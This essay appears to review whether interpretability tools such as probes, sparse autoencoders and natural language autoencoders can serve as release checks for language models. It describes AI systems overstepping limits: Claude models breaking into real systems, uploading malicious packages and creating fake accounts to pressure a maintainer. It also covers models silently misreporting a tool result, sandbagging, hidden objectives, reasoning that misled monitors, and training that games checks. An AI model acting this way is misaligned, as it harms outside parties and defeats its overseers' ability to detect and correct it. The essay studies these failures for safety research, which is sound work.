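During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's text, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its result, and it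 outweighed the feature for numbers ending in 92.

The two methods agree on how the model got its answer. For safety, it matters more whether the model meant to mislead the user, and the graph provides little evidence about that. The NLA's text mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, and they saw no sign of an earlier plan to deceive. Their interpretation is plausible but still depends on the NLA.

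Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they share weaknesses. A probe, an SAE and an NLA may all read the same activations, so the topic of a conversation could mislead all three. An NLA could also be wrong because its verbalizer learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Evidence from outside the activations is more independent. For example, people could read the faulty training data behind the unexpected Russian replies for themselves. Researchers can also plant a fact and see whether a tool recovers it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that had been further trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and gave the difference to an NLA. Its text revealed the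 word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with naturally occurring facts, in which an NLA has to reveal an essay writer's native language.

Anyone can check the answers to these tests, so success on them is more convincing than agreement between two uncertain readings. But the answer is a secret word or a native language, which is much simpler than a motive.

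### False claims in NLA text

Unlike a probe, an NLA writes sentences that may mix true and false claims. In the rhyme experiment, its text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from its output that could be checked against each passage and judge whether they were true. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

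Broad claims were true more often than specific ones. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were also true more often when they had appeared at several preceding tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to a single detail.

Another test was to delete claims one at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

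These rules apply to claims about the input text. Nobody has shown that they also work for claims about a model's beliefs or motives, the claims a release check would need. Repetition across neighbouring activations may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because those activations share much of their information and can produce the same mistake.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards a text that lets the reconstructor identify the right activation. A false description can do that, just as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a closely related system, whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

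Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested a related worry, that the text might contain a hidden code. They paraphrased it, shuffled its points and translated it into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This suggests that most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning. It doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld, because a false claim remains false when it is paraphrased or translated. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation. A developer would need a test of that kind before relying on a sentence about a motive.

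### Testing evaluation awareness without ground truth

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't mark individual readings as right or wrong. Instead, they changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found it in the NLA's text for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens. Two of the researchers graded 186 of these texts by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

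The researchers first compared tests with real use. They treated the rate for real coding work, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate for ordinary Claude.ai conversations was less than 1%.

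With only 50 transcripts, the true noise floor could be between about 0.5% and 14%. A reading of 26% is well above that range, but one of 6% could easily be noise. Since both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations, the method may sometimes flag the topic of testing rather than a belief about being tested.

For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model with directions associated with being tested. Adding these directions raised the NLA's readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered the readings. This shows that the NLA responds to content about being tested in the activations. It can't show how often the model comes to believe on its own that it is being tested, because the researchers had put that content there.

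For the third comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results make it very unlikely that the readings are random. They are less good at ruling out that the readings reflect exam format, which had misled Devbunova's first probe. Benchmark questions often look like exams and real requests usually don't, and in the chemistry example the rewriting removed the exam format too. The researchers tried to make the grading model ignore descriptions of format alone, but it still counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model may recognise a benchmark's format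 without concluding that someone is testing it. Rewriting real requests as exam questions would help to separate recognising the format from concluding that it's a test, but none of the three comparisons did this.

The researchers concluded that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but warned that the measure is relative and uncalibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA figure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, and the NLA's text showed no sign of awareness even at tokens next to such remarks.

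The number of tokens also affects the result. If false alarms on different tokens were independent, a method that wrongly flagged 4% of transcripts with 50 tokens would flag about a third with 500, so a limit chosen for one number of tokens doesn't carry over to another. Comparing two conditions on the same model is safer than comparing different models, because each model usually has its own NLA, which may be better or worse at detecting awareness.

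### Negative results for sparse autoencoders, and the replies

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE features did. They had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations. Detectors built from several SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar data but worse on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The linear probe did almost perfectly on both the familiar and the new data.

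A feature labelled "harmful intent" could cover only some of the requests that people would give that label. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or the model may not represent it as a single concept.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of SAEs on several tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers described how promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it moved away from SAE research because it had learned more from practical tasks than from months of improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations.

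Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic and later a co-author of the NLA paper, disputed part of this interpretation. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors for unfamiliar data, so the experiment was weak evidence about whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a detector may use, based on their understanding of those features. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they had changed priorities because of several failed applications and known defects, and that SAEs should help with tasks people care about to justify the investment.

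Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts people already know but are especially good for finding ones they don't, which could reconcile the results. This fits DeepMind's experience, in which an SAE feature exposed the question marks in its data, although Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar problems with simpler tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reaches much the same conclusion and recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. A developer could likewise use an SAE or an NLA to find a possible flaw, then train a probe for it on matched examples.

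## What internal checks add to behavioural tests

An internal check can improve a release decision only if it catches flaws that behavioural tests miss. Suppose 100 models have a serious flaw and behavioural tests catch 80 of them. An internal check with the same 80% sensitivity might catch the same 80 models and add nothing, or it might catch all 20 that the tests missed. Researchers have to run both kinds of test on the same flawed models to find out which. They have done this a few times with models they made flawed on purpose, and attacks by Claude models on real computer systems in 2026 allow a less artificial comparison.

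### What behavioural tests miss

Testers can show that a model has an ability by seeing it succeed once, but an alignment test has to establish what the model will do whenever it gets the chance to misbehave. Good behaviour in one situation may not carry over to others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers alignment testing a much harder scientific problem. Its paper *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent". These tests cover only situations that someone thought of, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

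Developers have partly made up for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Older models needed to write out the steps of a hard problem, so a monitor could follow them, but this is becoming less true. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though neither result means that these models are hiding anything.

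Testers can also stop a model and ask what it thinks is happening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for detecting test awareness. A question prompts the model to review the whole conversation, so it may reach a conclusion it hadn't reached when it acted. The model may also lie. An NLA's input is a single activation from the moment the model acted, which gives it less to draw new conclusions from, although its output can still contain fabricated details.

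### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, did not.

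The three successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the model's internals, so internal access alone may not explain their success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the effects of the two by giving an automated auditor different sets of tools for investigating the same model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of the model's training had included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. The second stage had taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just notice behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes.

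| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Success rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, with the planted documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

In the bottom row, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. It did worse when it could search all the data, because it assumed the flaw came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. So the NLA was most useful when the data lacked the evidence or the agent overlooked it. A developer with a real model may well face the same problem, since the data that caused a flaw can be rare or hard to recognise.

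The 12 to 15% figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a later layer, the output included individual biases but not the idea connecting them, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended an earlier scoring rubric, which they thought gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change may have been fair, but it makes their scores harder to compare with older ones. Agents with an NLA also did not find significantly more of the odd behaviours. They found these behaviours mainly by talking to the model, and the NLA helped to explain them. If the behaviours are bad enough, a developer can block a release without that explanation.

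In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI tested whether one team could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, in models prepared by another. The first team tried to identify which of five models hid their abilities under certain conditions. No method it tried, including reading activations, was reliable. Tests based on outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the hidden performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

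*AuditBench* (2026) makes the broadest comparison. It contains 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked. An automated investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour with different sets of tools. Some internal tools helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones had other models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Several tools that did well when researchers tested them alone didn't help the investigator much, perhaps because it had to decide where to use them and which results to trust.

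These games favour behavioural tests in one respect, because a flaw that researchers trained in usually shows up in conversation eventually. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances would be harder to catch with behavioural tests. The probe described earlier shows the clearest advantage of internal checks, because it separated true from false denials when their text didn't show which were true.

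### Mythos 5 before and after its release

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found some warning signs in both the model's behaviour and its internals, namely the reckless actions and signs of awareness mentioned earlier. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that AISI's tests found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as its predecessors to compromise safety research. Simula's researchers thought the system card had put such regressions under a reassuring headline.

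Another warning came when Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

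On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each incident, a model had to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models involved were Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

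Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the worst. The model read that a simulated employee regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then uploaded malicious code under the package's name. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, installed it. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

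AISI had a separate incident in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that this did no real harm.

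Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built a simulated exercise like this, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a behavioural test could easily find the flaw once it included the right situation. An internal check would probably have missed the flaw in the original audit too, because it can read only the activations that a test produces, and no test had put the model in that situation.

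The incidents led Anthropic to raise its risk rating to "low" in August, as SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) also reports. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. The independent evaluator METR reviewed part of the argument. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the readings and evaluations behind it.

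### What the investigators learned from activations

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures. Mythos 5 had kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the company took this as evidence of what the model believed. It now says it shouldn't have based such strong claims on the model's statements.

Behavioural experiments did the most to change Anthropic's view. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly called the evidence real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to uploading the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the model wrote that they might be in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it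 still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of those replays. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package there.

The model's answers to questions were less dependable. It admitted possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told its answer was a private note no operator would read.

Anthropic then used two internal tools to look for doubts the model had not expressed. The NLA's text indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had called it simulated. The second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" scored slightly higher where the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched comparison). Anthropic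 called these results inconclusive on their own. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one example, the NLA's text mentioned a "real Stripe Checkout page", which could mean either a working page or one outside the simulation.

The NLA's output also suggested that models were rationalising. It contained a stable signal of this in 10 of 210 answers in which the internal research model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on anyway. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model chose to stop. This is the right comparison, but because the signal appeared in about 5% of the answers where the model carried on, it would take roughly 60 answers where it stopped, all without the signal, to show a difference. Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text the model was writing.

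The more important difficulty with Mythos 5 may be that there was little deception to detect. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. If its reasoning had led it to a convenient belief, an accurate reading of its activations could show the same belief. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulations the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that everything is simulated.

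A developer can't tell from a reading that a model thinks it is in a test whether the model's ordinary behaviour would be better or worse. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 used that suspicion as an excuse to behave worse.

Written reasoning misled an automated monitor as well. Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the model's reasoning was included, and about 50% when it was removed. The reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model, where the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it caused. Anthropic also tried the activation probes from its cyber safeguards, which flagged more than 40% of turns in each of three transcripts. But many of these turns came before the model had reached the internet. The probes detect hacking, authorised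 or not, so Anthropic can't use them in tests where hacking is the task.

### Amodei and Nanda on finding deceptive models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for internal checks in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A language model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written by developers, who often can't explain why a model does one thing and not another. Amodei thinks this ignorance is behind many of the most serious risks. Training could produce a tendency to deceive or seek power, and behavioural tests would find no sign of it in a model that deceived well. Sceptics would also be hard to persuade of the danger, because nobody could show them a model's plan.

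Amodei proposed something like an MRI scan for AI. A developer would scan a model for signs of deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that attackers could exploit, retrain it if necessary, and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing and releasing the most capable models. He valued them chiefly because alignment training may teach a model to look good to whoever is judging it, while a scan that nobody has used in training is an independent test of whether the model has changed. He wanted tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems, and worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

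In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agrees that behaviour can be faked and that looking inside a model is a natural response. But he thinks this argument compares behavioural tests as they are with interpretability as people wish it were. Real tools leave part of each activation unexplained and miss some concepts. To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to rule out deception in what the tools miss, and they have no reliable examples to check this against. A method that works on today's models might also fail on more capable ones, and those models might learn to obscure their thoughts.

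Nanda doubts that any current approach will reliably show that an advanced model is safe, and recommends combining several imperfect ones rather than relying on behaviour alone. Interpretability can still help to explain strange behaviour, monitor models with little compute and make other tests more informative. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example that had influenced him. In that study, researchers changed the model's activations but judged the result by its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he co-wrote, made practical uses of this kind his team's priority.

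Amodei and Nanda could both support starting an investigation when an internal check finds a problem. They disagree about how much a check that finds nothing could ever establish, and the evidence so far supports Nanda. With 2027 weeks away, the tools detect a planted motive in only a small minority of attempts, and Anthropic's own interpretability team doesn't trust them as a first line of defence. Amodei's point about independence is still a good reason to keep working on the tools, especially as models write down less of their reasoning, but it doesn't justify relying on them before they work.

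### Combining the two results

A developer that runs both kinds of test will get one of four combinations:

| Behavioural tests | Internal check | What the results warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Release may go ahead if the behavioural tests and safeguards would justify it anyway; the internal reading adds only as much as its measured sensitivity allows |
| Alarm | Clean | Treat the alarm as real; a clean internal reading doesn't excuse harmful behaviour |
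| Clean | Alarm | Hold the release and test the situations in which the suspected flaw would show |
| Alarm | Alarm | Stop and fix the model if the behaviour is serious; use the internal reading to look for the cause |

It would be a mistake for a developer to use the second row to explain away bad behaviour. The internal research model broke into a stranger's computer, but apart from one passage that looked like rationalisation, Anthropic found no sign in the activations behind the model's written reasoning that it was concealing doubts.

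Internal checks are meant for the case in the third row, which is also where their false alarms do the most damage. Holding the release lets the developer look for behaviour that would confirm the reading. If the developer finds none, it has to decide how much the failed search proves, because a model can behave well in one run by luck. The research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

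When a developer relies on a clean result, behavioural tests should meet the same standard as internal checks. Nobody knows how often an alignment audit catches flaws its designers didn't foresee, and the Mythos 5 audit missed a severe one. An alarm from an internal check, however, needs evidence that the signal is labelled correctly, whereas people can see the harm if a model uploads malicious code to a public site, even if they disagree about the model's motive.

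Two clean results are also worth less than they seem if the checks tend to miss the same models. Let the behavioural tests miss a share *m₁* of flawed models and the internal check a share *m₂*. The share that both miss is

*m₁m₂* + *ρ*√[*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, both miss 4% when *ρ* is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and the full 20% when it is 1. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only in the first case.

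Whether two checks make independent errors can change a release decision. Suppose 10% of models are flawed, and each check misses 20% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. One clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 2.4%. A second clean result lowers it to about 0.5% if the checks' errors are independent, but leaves it at 2.4% if the second check always gives the same result as the first. A developer that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should block a model when the chance of a flaw is above about 2%, so it would release this model if the errors were independent and block it if the second check always matched the first.

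A second alarm can mislead if both checks are reacting to the topic of the conversation. At a base rate of 1%, one alarm from a check that is about eight times as likely to go off when a flaw is present as when it is absent means a 7.5% chance of a flaw. Two independent alarms from such checks raise that to about 39%, but if both are reacting to the topic, the second adds no evidence and the chance stays at 7.5%.

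Checks on the same model can fail together for several reasons. They usually use the same test conversations, so a situation missing from one is missing from both. Developers often use similar language models to judge the results of each. A model's written reasoning also becomes part of its own input, so an argument that misleads a monitor can also affect the activations that a probe or an NLA reads later. To measure how much an internal check adds, researchers need to take the flawed models that passed the behavioural tests and report how many the check caught. They also need to report how many sound models it flagged.

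## How training and repeated testing can make a check less reliable

Researchers validate a check on a particular model at a particular time. The developer may later apply the check to a successor, run it on one snapshot after another until one passes, or use its readings to decide how to train. Any of these can make the measured error rates no longer accurate, even if the check hasn't changed.

### Moving a check to a new model

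A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, its activations may have a different length, and the number at a given position may carry different information. Probes are therefore most likely to transfer between models that share a base, such as a pretrained model and the chat model made from it.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes that detect harmful requests still work after a model is trained further. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The extra training had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.015 to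 +0.053. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so measuring the angle can't replace retesting the probe.

The false-alarm rate was less stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68% when applied to the reasoning models. Their AUROC on the same set of prompts barely changed.

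Feature labels in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models and found that they reconstructed the chat versions' activations only 7 to 9% worse. But the features often responded to different things in the chat versions. In one small Gemma model, only 5 of the 64 features most associated with harmful requests in the base version were also among the top 64 in the chat version. A label written for the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model, even if the SAE still reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

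Even brief training can change SAE readings. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained a very small Gemma model on 2,000 logic examples. At a late layer, the trained model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original model's, but the similarity of the SAE readings was only 0.56. A feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in an activation can switch it on or off. A last round of training before release could therefore invalidate a check that worked on the previous snapshot.

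A check's score can fall even when the check still works, because the model's beliefs may have changed. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for true statements to Qwen3-14B, then trained the model on synthetic documents that presented invented things as real. The probes' AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the model had also become more credulous. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The lower AUROC could therefore reflect less accurate probes or a real change in what the model believed.

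Refitting a probe on the new model doesn't ensure that it detects truth, either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares a refitted probe with an older one that was left unchanged. Both were perfect on held-out examples in which the true answer was also the one the prompt called for. When the two answers differed, the older probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, which means the refitted probe almost always ranked false answers above true ones. The held-out examples couldn't reveal this problem because, like the examples used for fitting, they didn't include cases where the two answers differed.

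So a developer has to do two separate jobs for each new model. It has to refit whatever no longer matches the model's activations, and then measure the errors again on cases that played no part in the fitting:

| Check | What to refit | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The threshold, and the direction if the probe ranks cases less well | Both error rates, including on harmless cases that resemble the flaw |
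| SAE feature | The SAE, if it reconstructs activations less well | What each feature used in the check now responds to |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Both halves, which learned from the old model's activations | Its false-alarm rate in ordinary use and how often its claims are wrong |

### Testing snapshots until one passes

Suppose a check catches 90% of flawed snapshots, and a developer tries five flawed ones. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten, it is about 65%. Snapshots from the same training run are similar, so the check will often give them the same result. If it always did, the chance would stay at 10% no matter how many the developer tried.

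The chance that a model is flawed after a pass also depends on how many earlier snapshots failed. Assume that 10% of training runs produce a flaw, that every snapshot from such a run has it, and that the check misses 10% of flawed snapshots and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the first snapshot passes, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10% again. After two failures and a pass it is 50%, and after four failures and a pass it is about 99%. Someone who saw only the final pass would put the chance at about 1.2% in every case.

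These figures assume that the developer did nothing about the flaw between tests. In practice, the developer would usually try to fix the model after an alarm, and if the repair worked, the earlier failures would be little evidence about the new snapshot. But a repair can also remove whatever set off the alarm and leave the rest of the flaw in place. The model could pass the same check in either case, so a pass doesn't show which happened.

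After Anthropic published the system card for its Claude 4 models in 2025, a critic publicly argued that a company will always release a model that passes if it runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training and stops when enough of them look good. Passing would then be weak evidence, because a model that had learned only the tested cases or was deceiving its testers would also pass. The critic asked what Anthropic would have seen differently if the model had been deceptive.

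Staff who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests. When they had used one test heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They also thought watching the model develop was useful, since a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. But they acknowledged that they had not held any test back completely until the end, and that repeating an audit until investigators could find nothing more would eventually create the same problem. They described the assessment as a pilot, not as proof that the model was safe.

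I find the reply fairly persuasive for that release, which Anthropic justified mainly by the model's limited capabilities. It would be much less persuasive for a release that depended on the check finding no problem, because the critic would then be questioning the main evidence.

### Using the readings in training

Besides using a check to select among finished snapshots, developers can use it during training by rewarding the model for good readings. Researchers have found that this kind of training can stop a check from raising alarms without removing the flaw it was meant to detect. A clean reading may then show only that the model has learned to avoid setting off the check.

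A thought experiment from this debate shows why it matters how a developer uses the check. Suppose only one training approach in ten produces a sound model, and a check passes 90% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. A developer that discards each model that fails and tries another approach until one passes gets a sound model half the time. If it instead trains every model to pass, and this teaches flawed models to pass without fixing their flaws, the chance of getting a sound model stays at 10%.

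*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the conclusion that training on a check is always worse than discarding the models that fail it. Such training may make a pass less informative, but it may also make more models sound. Suppose 10% of models are sound without this training, and discarding those that fail gives the developer a 50% chance of a sound model. If training on the check made it worthless but raised the share of sound models to 60%, training would be better. If it raised the share only to 30%, discarding would be better. The developer couldn't use the worthless check to find out which of these had happened.

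The same post points out that throwing models away is less effective in practice than in the thought experiment. A company may be able to afford very few failed runs. The runs also have much in common, including the people who designed them, so each failure is a reason to think the next attempt is less likely to work.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides the best evidence for using internal signals in training. The researchers used probes as the alignment signal and kept updating them as the model changed. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, the honesty test discussed earlier, rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, with no loss of general ability. New probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. When given harmful requests, the trained models provided less harmful help, but they explicitly refused at most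 1% of the requests and often wrote broken text or answered a different question.

A more general argument for the approach is that all alignment training rewards some imperfect measure of what people want, and some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using a model's internals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. It calls this intentional design.

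Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". The worry is that this training will remove the independent test that Amodei hoped a scan would provide. Nanda thinks researchers should study the technique's benefits and risks rather than rule it out, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes the same position.

That paper weakens the claim that such training always destroys a developer's ability to monitor a model, but it doesn't show that a release check would still be reliable after the training. The new probes were scored on held-out examples of the same kind as those used to fit them, and the researchers leave open what stronger training pressure would do. Even if a new probe works, it has no track record, so the developer would have to validate it from the beginning.

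I think the reasonable compromise is to allow research that trains models on some internal signals, but to keep others out of training completely, including any check that can hold or block a release.

Keeping a check from influencing training takes more than leaving it out of the reward. Anthropic used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview's training and changed that training partly because of what it found. This was sensible, but if staff keep revising the training until no feature looks worrying, they are also selecting for clean readings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model has a section on "contamination or 'Goodharting'". The second term comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

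### Keeping a check independent

The most important remedy is a reserved check, which nobody uses to train models, choose between snapshots or adjust other checks. The developer runs it once, on the version it intends to release. The reserved check should use a different method and different data from the everyday checks. How different it needs to be is an open question. Researchers could study this by using one detection method to train the AuditBench models, then measuring how much worse the other methods perform.

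A reserved check loses its independence when it raises an alarm, because the developer will want to see the evidence and fix the model. If the repaired model then passes, the check has helped to select it. It is still better to show the details to the people doing the repair, because a flaw they can't see is very hard to fix. The developer can then move that check to everyday use and test the repaired model with another reserved one. It therefore needs several reserved checks before it starts.

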